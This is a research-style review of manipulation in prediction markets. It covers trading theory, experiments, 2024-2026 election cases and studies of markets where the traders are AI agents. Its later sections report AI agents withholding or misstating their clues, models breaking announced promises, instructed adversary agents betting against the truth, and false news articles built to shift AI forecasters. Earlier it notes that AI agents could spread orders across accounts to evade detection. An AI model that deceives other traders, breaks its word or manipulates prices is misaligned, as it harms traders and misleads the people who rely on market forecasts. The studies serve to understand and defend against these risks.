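Suppose two people each toss a coin in private, and a market with b at 100 asks whether both coins landed heads. The price starts at 25%. Alex trades first, then Bailey, then Alex again. If Alex has heads and honestly moves the price to 50% in the first trade, the average profit is $14. If Alex has tails and moves it to 0%, the profit is $29. If Alex instead waits for Bailey to trade, Alex can infer Bailey's result from the new price and then move the price to 0% or 100%. Waiting earns an average of $35 whether Alex has heads or tails.

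The incentive reverses when traders have overlapping evidence. Suppose an event has a 50% chance, and Alex and Bailey each have a separate test that is right 80% of the time whatever the outcome. The first to trade earns about $19 on average and the second about $13, so both want to go first.

*What You Jointly Know Determines How You Act* (Gao, Zhang and Chen, 2013) analysed both patterns in LMSR markets where traders take turns in a known order. Earlier work had shown that traders race to reveal their information when it is independent once the outcome is fixed, as with the two tests. Gao and colleagues proved that when the information is independent to begin with, as with the coins, traders whose final turns come later wait for the others to finish. For more complicated cases, they studied a three-turn market in which the first trader has one of two possible pieces of information. In any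 equilibrium, that trader is honest, waits, or sometimes bluffs by making the same report with either piece of information.

A sponsor can discourage waiting by reducing b over time, which Chen and Pennock call a discounted LMSR. If b fell to 40 before Alex's second turn, Alex would earn only $14 on average by waiting, slightly less than by trading at once with heads and much less than by trading at once with tails. But the smaller b would also make the later price, which decision-makers usually look at, cheaper to manipulate.

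Even if traders wait, the price can still become accurate eventually. Chen and Pennock describe a proof by Michael Ostrovsky that, for suitable contracts, the price in any equilibrium eventually reflects all the traders' information. A contract on whether the two coins differ is an exception, because each trader sees only one coin and so has no reason to move the price from 50%.

### When others suspect a manipulator

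Hanson and Oprea assume that traders know how manipulators tend to behave. Traders in a new market have no history to learn this from, and an operator could use AI agents to spread its orders across accounts that look unrelated. *Price Manipulation in Prediction Markets* (Huang and Shoham, 2014) also points out that Hanson and Oprea's result doesn't cover markets run by a market scoring rule such as the LMSR.

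Chen and colleagues found that a trader with a known outside stake can still win the others' trust in an LMSR market where that trader goes first. Suppose b is 100 and Alex receives $1 for each point in the final price. Alex has either good news, which makes the event 60% likely, or bad news, which makes it 40% likely. Bailey trades last and wants only a trading profit. If Alex has bad news, he would gain $20 by convincing Bailey that it is good. Reporting 60% would cost Alex only $8 on average, so Bailey has no reason to believe that report.

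Alex can make good news believable by reporting 71%. This costs about $3 on average if the news is good but almost $21 if it is bad, so only someone with good news would do it. Bailey then corrects the price to 60%, but anyone who looked between the two trades would have seen 71%. If Alex's stake were $10 a point, Alex would have to report about 99% to be believed. Chen and colleagues also found equilibria in which the first trader makes the same report whether the news is good or bad, so the information is lost.

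The signal fails if Bailey doesn't know whether Alex has a stake. Alex could then report 60% after bad news, at a cost of $8, and look like an honest trader with good news.

Huang and Shoham considered a more extreme manipulator, who has no information, wants the highest possible final price and doesn't care about money. If the honest trader who trades afterwards knows this, the manipulator's trade has no effect. If the honest trader suspects nothing, the manipulator can move the price furthest by pretending to have the best possible news. If the honest trader has suspicions, the manipulator still does best by imitating someone with good news, but always pretending to have the best news can backfire, because such news may be so rare that the trade looks suspicious. The manipulator therefore sometimes has to choose at random which good news to fake.

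### Trade limits

Huang and Shoham proposed a defence for markets where nobody suspects manipulation. The platform limits how far a trader can move the price in one turn. With a limit of five percentage points, raising the price from 50% to 90% takes at least eight turns, and honest traders can respond between turns.

Traders reveal what they know when they make a move smaller than the limit, because they stop once the price reaches the figure they believe is right. A manipulator pretending to have extremely good news will usually keep pushing the price for longer than anyone else. Huang and Shoham therefore suggest stopping the market once all but one of the traders have made a move smaller than the limit.

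They tested this in simulations with two to four traders. Under the best conditions, stopping early cut the error to about a tenth of what it would have been had trading continued. In most settings, with small enough limits, the manipulator was the last to finish more than 80% of the time, and the best limits often needed fewer than ten rounds. The method worked less well when honest traders also tended to have very good news, because they then behaved much like the manipulator. Limits that were too small sometimes reduced accuracy, because the first few moves revealed nothing.

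The simulated traders took turns in a fixed order, had one account each and thought only about their current trade. On an open market, an operator with ten accounts could move the price ten times the limit in each round. A manipulator who knew the stopping rule could also pretend to have moderately good news and finish early, so that the platform ignored an honest trader's remaining information.

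### Decision markets

In a decision market, the prices determine which option someone will try. Suppose a company must choose between two suppliers and runs a market on each one's chance of delivering on time. It will hire the supplier whose market has the higher price and refund all bets in the other market, because nobody will find out whether the other supplier would have delivered on time.

Supplier A is priced at 60% and supplier B at 55%. Alex knows that A's price is right but that B's true chance of delivering on time is only 20%. If Alex lowers only B's price, to 20%, the company hires A and refunds the bets on B, so Alex earns nothing. If Alex also lowers A's price to 19%, and no one trades afterwards, the company hires B, which will probably deliver late. The false bet on A is refunded, and the accurate bet on B earns Alex $26 on average with b at 100.

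Chen and colleagues cite a proof by Abraham Othman and Tuomas Sandholm that no scoring rule can make honesty strictly best for an expert when the decision-maker always picks the option with the highest reported chance. Yiling Chen, Ian Kash and others later found scoring rules that reward honesty when the decision is partly random.

Suppose the company hires the supplier with the higher market price 90% of the time and the other 10% of the time, and divides each trading gain or loss by the chance of hiring that supplier. Gains and losses on the less likely supplier are then ten times as large but count only 10% of the time. A trader's average earnings from each market are the same whichever supplier is ahead, so the trader has no reason to influence the choice. Alex still expects $26 from correcting B's price, but lowering A to 19% would now lose $41 on average.

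The drawback is that the company hires the worse supplier one time in ten and has to cover much larger payouts when it does. Cutting the chance to 1% would make those payouts a hundred times their normal size. A public authority might also find it hard to justify choosing a policy by lottery, especially if the lottery picked a policy that traders in its own market had just rated worse.

Randomisation removes only the incentive that comes from trading profits. If the prices were at their correct values of 60% and 20%, supplier B could move both to about 40%, with its own slightly higher. It would lose $17 on average but raise its chance of being hired from 10% to 90%, so the attack would be profitable if the contract were worth more than about $22 to it. To deter a supplier that expected to make $1 million from the contract, the company would have to set b to about $4.6 million.

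## Experiments and cases of price manipulation

Other traders can profit by correcting a false price, and early experiments suggested they usually do so quickly. In 2004, the economists Justin Wolfers and Eric Zitzewitz reviewed the evidence and found that manipulation had hardly any visible effect on prices after a short transition. Later experiments gave manipulators more money or tracked prices for longer, and some found much larger or longer-lasting effects.

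### Racetracks and early election markets

For *Can Asset Markets Be Manipulated?* (1998), the economist Colin Camerer placed bets of $500 and $1,000 on horses and cancelled them before the race. Racetrack bets go into a shared pool, and a horse's displayed odds depend on its share of the pool. Camerer's bets visibly shortened a horse's odds, so other bettors might have suspected inside information and followed. He compared each horse with a similar one he had not bet on. The horses he bet on drew slightly more money from other people, but the net effect was close to zero. According to Rasooly and Rozzi, he cancelled the bets after about 12 minutes, and their effect seems to have vanished within about 20.

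Camerer's racetrack experiment is weak evidence about prediction markets. Races are frequent, so regular bettors probably agree on roughly what a horse's odds should be. Camerer also withdrew his bets before the race, whereas a manipulator in a prediction market can leave money in the market until the event.

Paul Rhode and Koleman Strumpf tried to manipulate prices on the Iowa Electronic Markets, a small academic exchange, during the 2000 US presidential race. They found no lasting effect, but they made only 15 bets on two related markets, too few to detect a modest one. They also studied attempts from the early twentieth century, when politicians sometimes bet on themselves to look stronger. Other researchers have described an attempt during the 1999 Berlin state election and an apparent one during the 2012 US presidential election. These cases show that people try to manipulate election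 markets. They are weaker evidence of whether the attempts work, because nobody knows what the prices would have been without them.

### Laboratory markets

In a laboratory, researchers know what an asset is worth and can run the same market with and without manipulators. Hanson, Oprea and Porter (2006), in *Information Aggregation and Manipulation in an Experimental Market*, had volunteers trade an asset worth 0, 40 or 100. Each trader learned one value the asset did not have. If it was worth 40, some knew that it wasn't 0 and others knew that it wasn't 100, so they could identify the value only by combining their clues.

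In some of these markets, half the traders also earned more when prices were higher. These traders bid more, but prices were as accurate as in the markets without them, because the other traders allowed for the bias by changing the prices at which they were willing to trade. This was easy to do because all the manipulators wanted to push the price the same way. In Hanson and Oprea's later model, traders can also discount a manipulator's average target.

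In *Can Manipulators Mislead Prediction Market Observers?* (2008), Oprea and co-authors added observers to an experimental market. The observers saw only the prices and had to forecast the asset's value, and some traders were given a stake in those forecasts. These traders tried to move prices, but the researchers found no evidence that the observers became less accurate. Even without manipulators, though, prices reflected only part of what the traders knew.

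A very simple program can distort a price. In *Price Manipulation in an Experimental Asset Market*, Helena Veiga and Marc Vorsatz (2009) added a program that had no information about the asset, bought a fixed number of shares early in each trading period and sold them later. Compared with markets without the program, the final price was higher when the asset's true value was low and no different when it was high.

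Deck, Lin and Porter (2013) gave manipulators more favourable conditions in *Affecting Policy by Manipulating Prediction Markets*. The manipulators had plenty of money and cared only about influencing the people who used the prices to make forecasts. They made prices much less informative and misled those people.

The results probably differ because the manipulators had different budgets and motives. In the 2006 experiment, manipulators earned a bonus on top of their ordinary trading profits, so each overpriced purchase reduced their earnings. The 2013 manipulators had no such reason to hold back, and honest traders couldn't exhaust the manipulators' funds. A campaign that treats trading losses as an advertising expense is more like the 2013 manipulators.

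In *Manipulation and (Mis)trust in Prediction Markets* (Choo, Kaplan and Zultan, 2022), volunteers acting as managers chose a policy after watching a market. When the market contained manipulators, the managers made too little use of the information that prices still carried. Managers who thought there might be manipulators also chose worse policies, even when there were none. An attacker might therefore be able to discredit a market just by spreading a credible rumour that it is being manipulated.

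Laboratory experiments have given mixed support to the theory that informed traders delay or bluff. In markets where people took turns in a fixed order, Lian Jian and Rahul Sami (2012) found that traders delayed more when their clues were most useful in combination, as the theory predicts, but did not bluff more.

Most laboratory traders are students betting on abstract quantities, such as the number of balls in an urn. A session lasts an hour or two, which is too short to show whether a distortion would survive for a month.

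### A field experiment on 817 markets

Rasooly and Rozzi addressed that gap on Manifold, which then had about 10,000 active users. Between December 2023 and April 2024, they randomly assigned 817 yes-or-no markets to three groups. In one group they bought Yes contracts until the price rose by five percentage points, in another they bought No contracts until it fell by five, and they left the third alone. They recorded prices every hour for 30 days and again after 60 days.

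Each market had at least 10 traders when the researchers bet, and an average of 27. The researchers excluded any market that would have cost more than 200 units of Manifold's play money to move. Users could turn 100 units into a $1 charity donation, so distorting all 556 markets in the first two groups cost at most about $1,100.

The bets opened a gap of ten points between the average prices of the Yes and No groups. The gap shrank to 7.5 points after a week, then much more slowly, to 6.9 points after 30 days and 5.6 after 60. At 60 days, 56% of the original shift remained, or 59% in markets that were still open. Unrelated news had moved many prices by then, so the estimate of the 60-day gap is imprecise, and the true gap could plausibly have been anywhere from 3 to 8 points.

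In their model, correction can be incomplete because traders dislike risk, so each bets only a limited amount against a price they think is wrong, and because the manipulator never sells. In a simulation with 11 traders of equal wealth and widely spread beliefs, trading eventually reversed about 40% of a five-point price shift. With 61 traders, it reversed 82%.

Traders may also learn from the false price. If the 11 traders moved their own beliefs 80% of the way towards the market price, only 16% of the shift disappeared. If they adopted the price completely, none of it did.

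The model implies that markets should recover faster if they have more traders, more activity or another source of probabilities, and the experiment's results were consistent with this.

| Feature of the market | Shift left after a week, with the feature | Shift left, without it | p-value of the difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Someone had traded in the previous 24 hours | 49% | 81% | 0.041 |
| Metaculus had the same question | 53% | 77% | 0.096 |
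| At least the median number of traders | 67% | 83% | 0.056 |
| At least the median number of comments | 69% | 84% | 0.071 |
| At least the median total volume | 69% | 81% | 0.191 |

Only the difference for recent trading is statistically significant at the 5% level. Rasooly and Rozzi did not assign these features at random, so markets with many traders may, for example, also concern better-known subjects. Even in the quarter of markets with the most traders, 63% of the shift remained after a week.

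Manifold already had many trading bots that looked for mispriced markets, so automation alone did not restore the prices. A bot can detect a sudden jump without determining whether the new price is wrong. AI agents that can research each question might do better, but this experiment did not test them.

Play money might have made Manifold's traders less eager to correct errors. In late 2024 the site introduced markets in a currency that users could exchange for dollars at close to face value, and Rasooly and Rozzi repeated their experiment on 110 of these markets. They raised half of the prices by four points and lowered the other half by four. They avoided five-point moves because their first paper was already circulating and a string of such moves might have looked suspicious. The average bet cost $15.72.

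In the dollar markets, the initial gap of 8.0 points fell to 5.9 after one day and 4.6 after six, so 58% of the shift remained. Prices reverted faster than in the main experiment, but the dollar markets were also more active. In play-money markets with recent trades, 49% of the shift remained after a week. The follow-up ended early because Manifold closed the dollar markets.

Rasooly and Rozzi think their results understate the risk, because they made only one bet per market and a real manipulator could keep betting. On the other hand, a five-point move is small enough to look plausible. A jump of 40 points would invite scrutiny and offer a much larger profit to anyone who corrected it. The experiment also provides little evidence about the largest markets, where moving the price costs far more and many more people are watching.

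### A rich trader among followers

Smart and colleagues used a simulation to study a trader who is wealthy enough to dominate a market. Their ordinary traders start with budgets of $100 to $1,000 and receive a noisy signal about an election at each step. Each trader then updates an estimate of what the contract is worth:

new estimate = (1 − s) × (signal − bias) + s × old estimate

Here, s is the trader's stubbornness, which averages 0.3. If an unbiased trader's estimate starts 20 points too high, the expected error after five steps is less than a tenth of a point when s is 0.3 and almost 12 points when s is 0.9.

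The wealthy trader, or "whale", has a lasting bias, so new signals never fully correct its estimate. It buys whenever the price is below that estimate, and the net demand pushes the price up. Over a wide range of settings, the other traders quickly traded against the whale. Doubling either the whale's error or its share of the market's capital would roughly double the distortion. When other traders partly copied the market price, the price could swing back and forth instead of settling.

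The model may overstate how well the market corrects manipulated prices. Its ordinary traders keep receiving new signals centred on the truth, which they may not get in an obscure race, and they face no gap between buying and selling prices. The model also uses public support for a candidate as the contract's correct value, whereas a real contract should reflect the chance of winning, which could be 90% for a candidate with 53% support.

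Smart and colleagues suggest considering limits on trade sizes or total budgets. Older markets had such limits. PredictIt, a US political betting site, capped positions at a few thousand dollars. Kalshi, by contrast, announced in 2024 that it could handle individual trades of up to $100 million.

### The 2024 presidential whale

The best-known whale, a French trader, bet on Donald Trump in 2024. Fortune (2024) reported that the trader used four Polymarket accounts (Fredi9999, PrincessCaro, Theo4 and Michie) and made a profit of about $40 million. Anyone who assumed that each account belonged to a different person would have counted this trader as four Trump backers.

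Smart and colleagues describe a $45 million bet that temporarily raised Trump's odds. The size of the effect is uncertain because other traders and news also moved the price. There is no proof that the trader wanted to mislead anyone. Fortune (2024) reported that Polymarket said he had extensive trading experience and was not acting nefariously. The company had an interest in saying so, but the bet paid off, and Rajiv Sethi withdrew his suggestion of manipulation. Nothing in the reporting suggests that AI was involved.

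### The cost of moving thin political markets

Most election markets are far smaller. *Gambling on Democracy* (2026), by the Anti-Corruption Data Collective (ACDC), examined 7,466 markets on the 2026 congressional races, using data up to August 10, and reported that 87% of them held less than $10,000. A companion release, ACDC's *A Handful of Bettors Are Setting the Odds on the 2026 Midterms*, describes the same 87% more broadly, as markets with either less than $10,000 in bets or very few traders. Either way, a modest sum could move the price in a large majority of these markets.

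According to the release, the top 1% of wallets on Polymarket's international site also accounted for 68% of the volume on these races. Ten wallets made up 17% of the volume and had bet on 426 of the 470 seats. This concentration makes prices depend on a few traders, but it is not evidence of manipulation. Someone trying to help one candidate would have little reason to bet on so many seats, so these ten wallets may well be run by professional traders or their software.

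The widely shared figure of "a few hundred dollars" for manipulating a prediction market is an estimate about a small Kalshi market. It appears in an August 2026 article by bangkokbiznews, a Thai news site, which seems to draw on reporting by Bloomberg News. The CNN presenter Harry Enten had quoted a Kalshi market on the next Speaker of the House, which had attracted only $16,000 in trades. The order book of a similar-sized market suggested that a bet of a few hundred dollars could move the odds by ten points, but nobody had carried out the attack. The article's headline instead presents the sum as the cost of creating a front-runner on Polymarket.

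The same article describes a real trade that cost about $44,000. Early in 2026, after San Jose's mayor, Matt Mahan, entered the race for governor of California, a Polymarket user called Fine-Tributary bought enough contracts to push Mahan's price to 96%. Polls put his support at about 4%. Other traders bet against Mahan and the price gradually fell, but by then the *New York Post* and the *California Post* had reported a surge of support.

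The price change was very large, and one account seems to have caused it. The trader's intent is unknown. They may have wanted publicity for Mahan, or they may have been an enthusiastic supporter who placed a large order without checking how few people were selling. No one has reported a link to an AI agent.

The press coverage cost little compared with Ibrahim and Zaki's estimate of $0.7 million to $1.0 million in net trading per news citation. Their estimate is an average over many price changes, and a jump to 96% is unusually newsworthy.

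A gap between a market price and the polls doesn't prove that the price is false, because a candidate with 4% support today may have a more than 4% chance of winning. San José Spotlight reported that Mahan was at 13% in a $4 million Kalshi market while polls had him below 5%, but traders could have reached the 13% price honestly.

### The Los Angeles mayoral race

Kalshi cites another large trade as evidence that its markets are robust. Michigan Public's *What a fake poll reveals about worries around prediction markets* reports the company's claim that a trader bet more than $1 million on Spencer Pratt, a Republican candidate for mayor of Los Angeles, and moved the odds for only nine seconds. If that is right, a trade more than 20 times as large as the Mahan trade had almost no lasting effect, presumably because many traders were ready to take the other side.

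The claim comes from Kalshi's own study, and a quick return to the previous price doesn't show that the previous price was right. In the days before the June 2026 primary, Pratt was the favourite for second place on both Kalshi and Polymarket, although the largest polls had him third (Michigan Public, *Kalshi and Polymarket crack down on paid influencers claiming election fraud*, 2026). He finished third and missed the run-off. Some of his supporters then cited the odds as evidence that the election was stolen. No one has shown that a manipulator caused this longer-lasting error or that AI agents contributed to it.

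### The fake Median Strategies polls

Someone can also try to move a market by giving its traders false information. About two months before the 2026 midterms, a fake company called Median Strategies published invented polls on the Los Angeles mayoral race and on elections in Wisconsin and Nevada. Several media organisations reported the figures as real, and Mayor Karen Bass shared a poll that put her ahead. Many people assumed the polls' author was trying to profit on prediction markets.

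The evidence for that is weak. The 21-year-old man behind the polls called them a short social experiment and denied placing any bets. People with knowledge of Kalshi's records told NPR, the US public radio network, that he had an account there but had not bet on those races. A Polymarket employee said he did not appear to have an account there, although the company's international site lets people trade anonymously. Neither check rules out a bet by a friend.

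Kalshi said that its markets "barely reacted" to the fake polls, while news outlets and campaigns treated them as genuine. If that is accurate, the traders were harder to fool than the press. The company did not say how much prices moved or for how long, and its spokesman was using the episode to defend election betting. The reports give no proof that the hoax was meant to manipulate a market, and they don't mention AI. A language model could easily write a plausible polling report, so the same hoax would now take very little work.

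People immediately suspected a betting scheme and doubted the markets, even though nobody had shown that a trade had taken place. Their reaction also resembles the distrust that Choo, Kaplan and Zultan found in the laboratory.

### Wash trading

In wash trading, someone trades with themselves, often through two accounts. The trades need not change the price, but they make a market look busier than it is. This matters for manipulation because observers tend to trust busy markets. In Rasooly and Rozzi's experiment, recent trading was associated with faster price correction, but fake trades would not bring in anyone to correct an error.

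Dubach looked for trades on Polymarket in which the same party was both buyer and seller. Across 600 markets in early 2026, these made up 1% of trading in the median market and 22% in the worst. The figures are lower bounds, because an operator can trade between accounts that have no obvious connection.

Other methods look for suspicious patterns. Before the 2024 election, the crypto risk firm Chaos Labs used blockchain records to identify high-volume traders, removed those who seemed to be doing normal business, such as market making, and searched the rest for signs of wash trading. This can catch more schemes than a direct count, but it can also flag honest traders, because software that buys and sells all day for a small margin produces some of the same patterns. Researchers using a pattern-based method on unregulated cryptocurrency exchanges have estimated wash trading at 25% to 70% of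 volume, but Dubach warns that those exchanges create different incentives.

Genuine trading volume can also overstate how well a market's price was protected from manipulation. Over $600 million of Polymarket's election trades took place after the races had ended, according to a *Wired* investigation quoted in Slashdot's *Over $600 Million In Polymarket Election Trades Took Place After Races Ended* (2026). Those trades came too late to protect the price while people were still using it as a forecast.

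### What the platforms investigate

The platforms have information that outsiders lack, such as records of customers' identities and devices. NPR's *Polymarket has investigated 'dozens' of election-related cases* (2026) describes a 16-person team that combines trading records with social media posts, campaign finance filings and banking data. An unnamed source said that Polymarket had referred at least two cases to the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, the federal regulator.

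Much of the enforcement effort targets insider trading, where someone bets using confidential information, so these cases are not a count of manipulated prices. Insider trading may be illegal and unfair to other traders, but it can make a price more accurate. Kalshi has fined candidates who bet on themselves and says it has blocked dozens of campaign staff, although one staff member told NPR that they had got around the ban.

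Shana Bautista, who leads the Polymarket team, said that when someone is trying to make an outcome look more likely, she would expect a pattern such as four or five new accounts trading in short bursts from the same device. An operator with AI agents could avoid this pattern fairly easily by giving each account its own device and schedule. The money behind the accounts might still connect them, and Bautista said that crypto trades are rarely completely anonymous.

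Trading records are better at showing who placed a bet than why. After the 2026 midterms, the *New York Times* questioned a Polymarket user's winning bets on Senate races. *Onchain data casts doubt on insider-trading theory* (Abrams, 2026), written for the crypto news site The Block, examined the user's wider trading history and found that it suggested explanations other than insider trading. A few well-timed bets look much less suspicious if the same person has made many others.

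Bautista's system produces hundreds of alerts a day, and she would not say what triggers them. It is therefore hard to tell from Polymarket's "dozens" of investigations how many manipulators it misses or how many honest traders it flags.

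## Markets in which the traders are AI agents

To correct distorted prices well, AI traders would need to infer what other traders know from price movements and avoid all making the same mistake. Experiments have found problems with both.

### Learning from other traders

Galanis had groups of three AI agents trade in an LMSR market on whether a company's profits would pass a target. The answer depended on three yes-or-no clues, such as whether sales in one country would pass a million. The agents took turns and traded one to three times each. Together they always had enough information to work out the answer, and Ostrovsky's proof implies that fully rational traders would eventually bring the price to the correct value, however hard the answer was to work out.

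In the easy version, each agent saw one clue, and the contract paid out if at least two of the three clues were yes. All three were yes. The first agent, seeing a yes, should move the price to 75%. The second can infer the first clue from that price and, also seeing a yes, should move the price to 100%.

In the hardest version, each agent saw two clues, and the contract paid out only if exactly two of the three were yes. All three were yes again, so the contract was worthless, but no agent could tell this from its own clues. The first two agents should leave the price at 50%. The third can then infer from their inaction that the contract is worthless, because if the clue it couldn't see had been a no, the second agent would have known that the contract would pay out and moved the price to 100%.

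Galanis ran 1,772 markets in January 2026 with eight models, most of them small or inexpensive, and 576 more in April with GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro.

| Difficulty | Median final price of the correct answer, January | Within 10 points of the truth, January | Within 10 points, April | More than 90 points off, January | More than 90 points off, April |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | almost 100% | 69% | 81% | 6% | 0% |
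| Medium | almost 100% | 69% | 100% | 15% | 0% |
| Hard | 73% | 44% | 51% | 26% | 19% |
| Very hard | 50% | 19% | 17% | 30% | 10% |

The April models made fewer confident mistakes than the January models but did not solve the hardest puzzle more often. Two-thirds of their markets on that puzzle closed between 40% and 60%, compared with 38% in January. A price near 50% is less harmful than a confident error, but agents that don't know the right price have little reason to trade against a manipulated one.

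None of these agents had a stake in distorting the price. The nearest thing to manipulation was the starting price, which Galanis set at 30%, 50% or 70%. Changing it had no detectable effect on the average error, but the experiment had little power to detect one. In the very hard markets, the worst results were worse when the starting price was closer to the truth.

### Withheld information and broken promises

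Galanis told some agents to maximise their profit over all their turns and others to consider only the current turn. In half the markets, agents could also post public messages. Neither the instructions nor the messages detectably changed the markets' accuracy. The experiment would probably have detected an average effect of the messages unless it was small, but it could have missed a modest effect of the strategic instructions. In theory, neither should affect accuracy when traders are rational, so we can't tell from this result whether the agents were too sophisticated to be affected or unable to follow a strategy.

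The finding that agents held back information in 99% of markets is based on a word count (private notes averaged 83.5 words and public messages 40), so it is weak evidence of deceit. A better test used another model to classify each public message as revealing, avoiding or misstating the agent's clue. The January agents revealed their clues more often in rounds 3, 6 and 9, the possible final rounds, even when they had another turn left. The first and second traders were no more open on their own last turns, when honesty could no longer hurt them. This suggests that the agents weren't planning ahead. They became more secretive after reading a summary of earlier results, which included the finding that public comments had not affected accuracy.

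Agents are more willing to break their word when the benefit is immediate. *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models in simple games in which players announce a move and then choose one privately. The models departed from the announced move in 56.6% of cases. In games with only two possible moves, they did so more than 70% of the time when it would benefit them individually. Most of their written reasoning didn't acknowledge that they were breaking a promise.

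However, the researchers had assigned the announcements, so the models had not chosen the promises they broke. The games also lasted one round and had no penalty for breaking a promise, whereas a market trader who posts a false message may have to trade with the same people again.

### The effective number of forecasters

Even honest AI traders may fail to correct one another if they make the same errors. Suppose N forecasters all have errors with variance σ², and the correlation between any two forecasters' errors is ρ. The variance of their average error is

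σ² × (1 + (N − 1)ρ) / N

With n independent forecasters, it would be σ²/n. Setting the two equal and solving for n gives the effective number of forecasters:

N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ)

*Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) traces this formula to Leslie Kish's 1965 work on survey sampling. For ten forecasters with a correlation (ρ) of 0.70, the effective number is 10 / (1 + 9 × 0.70) = 10 / 7.3, or about 1.4. Adding more forecasters barely helps, because the effective number can never exceed 1/ρ, which is about 1.43 here.

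Adding correlated forecasters can make a crowd less accurate. Suppose 20 people make independent errors, and an operator adds 80 copies of a model whose errors are the same size but have a correlation of 0.70 with one another. A simple average of all 100 forecasts is only as informative as an average of 2.2 independent forecasts, down from 20 before the copies joined. If the platform knew which accounts were copies, it could give them much less weight and raise that number to about 21. The same problem would arise in a market if the copies held 80% of the money.

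In *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets*, Begin, Gho and colleagues (2026) measured the correlation in simulated LMSR markets. Ten copies of Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, started with $100 each and traded on 50 questions from TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions. Each question had one right answer and one wrong answer. A copy could bet only when its confidence in an answer exceeded the answer's price, and it carried its gains and losses over to later questions.

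The correlation between the honest copies' errors was 0.70. Their market favoured the right answer 67.6% of the time, compared with 70.2% for a copy working alone. The difference is within the margin of error, but there is no sign that the extra traders helped. Markets with 5, 20 and 40 copies did about equally well.

The high correlation is unsurprising, because the copies had the same instructions and no private information. Their answers could differ only because they saw different prices and because models generate text with some randomness. In separate tests of single copies, increasing this randomness cut the correlation from 0.85 to 0.54 with little loss of accuracy. A further increase cut it to 0.21, but accuracy fell to 62%.

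### The effect of preference training

Developers commonly train models to favour the kinds of answers people prefer. Begin and colleagues found that this preference training makes copies of a model more alike. In Tulu 3, another open model, it raised the correlation between copies from 0.56 to 0.80 in the 8-billion-parameter version and from 0.47 to 0.75 in the 70-billion-parameter version. Ten copies of the larger version were equivalent to 1.9 independent copies before the training and 1.3 after it.

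The larger version's accuracy also rose, from 68% to 78%. A platform would probably prefer the more accurate model despite the correlation, but it would gain less from running several copies.

In another pair of models, the correlation rose from 0.18 to 0.64. This is weaker evidence, because the version without preference training was right only 54% of the time. A model with accuracy near chance makes nearly random errors, which keeps the correlation low.

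### Adversaries in markets and debates

Begin and colleagues also told some of the ten copies to work out the truth and bet against it. They compared these markets with multi-agent debates between the copies. Random guessing would be right 50% of the time.

| Adversaries among the ten agents | Market accuracy | Debate accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 67.6% | 74.0% |
| 5 | 59.2% | 67.3% |
| 8 | 58.8% | 50.0% |
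| 9 | 59.6% | 44.0% |

Debate worked better than the market with one adversary, but the market worked better with nine. This may be because debaters can make misleading arguments without losing money, while a trader who loses a bet has less money for the next question. But an attacker with outside funds could refill its accounts.

In another test, the software cancelled an adversary's bet whenever the correct answer already cost more than 65 cents. Accuracy rose from 55% to 77% with eight adversaries and from 58% to 75% with nine. Begin and colleagues call this self-deterrence, because overturning a confident price is expensive. But the restraint came from a rule the researchers programmed, not from the models' own decisions. An attacker with an outside stake could bet despite the cost.

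Much of the improvement probably came from removing most of the attack. A stricter rule cancelled 87% of the adversaries' bets and produced similar accuracy. The remaining bets may even have helped, because an adversary that shared the honest copies' misconception would have thought the wrong answer was true and bet on the right one while trying to bet on a false one.

These markets differ from real ones in several ways. The traders were copies of a small model that was usually 90% to 100% confident, whether or not it was right, so they bet heavily. The questions had known answers and only two options, while real traders forecast events that haven't happened yet. The adversaries were instructed to lie, so the results don't measure how often an agent would choose to.

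### Shared errors in larger models

Models from different companies also tend to make similar forecasts. Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, asked GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro about 568 resolved Metaculus questions and found that their errors had an average correlation of 0.77. At that correlation, three models are equivalent to about 1.2 independent forecasters. Spiro cites correlations of 0.1 to 0.3 as typical between people.

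Part of the 0.77 correlation would remain even if the models shared no biases, because each error also depends on the same unpredictable outcome. Suppose two forecasters predict coin flips, each independently picking 45% or 55% at random. Their forecasts are unrelated, but the correlation between their errors is 0.99, because nearly all of each error comes from the coin.

*Diversity is the Strength of the AI Crowd* (2026) avoids this problem by comparing the forecasts themselves, on questions from a 2025 Metaculus bot tournament. The strongest standard models made very similar forecasts, while those of Grok 4 and a specially trained open model differed more from the rest.

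Models' errors may be more correlated on questions whose answers they haven't already seen. In *Can LLMs Predict the Future?*, Li, Li and Cong (2026) gave four Claude and two Qwen models 3,000 Polymarket questions without letting them search for news. The average correlation between the models' squared errors was 0.42 on events resolved by the end of 2024 and 0.62 on events resolved from mid-2025. The increase was mainly among the Claude models, which tended towards the same cautious forecasts. Begin and colleagues also cite a survey of more than 350 language models, which found that the errors of more capable models were more correlated.

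These studies suggest that the shared errors also occur in larger models. However, they measured forecasts without trading, so they don't show how well newer models would correct one another in a market.

People who consult the same models could bring these errors into a human crowd. Spiro looked for this in 179 Metaculus questions that were open when ChatGPT launched in November 2022. Spiro allowed for movement towards the true outcome and found that the crowd's shift towards the models' forecasts was too small to distinguish from chance. The study had only a 23% chance of detecting an effect of the size it estimated, and it measured the new forecasts from February 2023, when few people had used such tools for long.

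### False news written for AI forecasters

When AI traders share a weakness, an attacker can use the same trick on many of them. Human traders check different things, so one fake poll is less likely to mislead many of them. If 200 accounts run on one model, an attacker can test false articles on a separate copy of that model and publish one that fools it, which will probably mislead many of the 200 accounts.

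*The Corroboration Illusion* (Lu and Zhang, 2026) tested whether false news articles could shift AI forecasts on 500 resolved questions. The articles were written with Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, and added to an archive of 17.4 million news articles. The forecasters, built on the same model or another of similar size, searched the archive and estimated probabilities. When a forecast began on the opposite side of 50% from the attacker's target, one false article moved it across 50% in 56% of cases, and ten did so in 89%. In one case, five false articles about missing reserves raised the estimated probability that the cryptocurrency company Tether would become insolvent from 15% to 95%.

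Some of these forecasts would have changed anyway. Running a forecaster twice moved 12% of forecasts across the line, and adding five balanced articles moved up to 30% of them towards yes. Five false articles moved 74%, so most of the effect came from the articles' claims. Attributing the articles to a major news agency rather than an obscure site made no difference. Articles written by one company's model also misled a forecaster built on another company's model.

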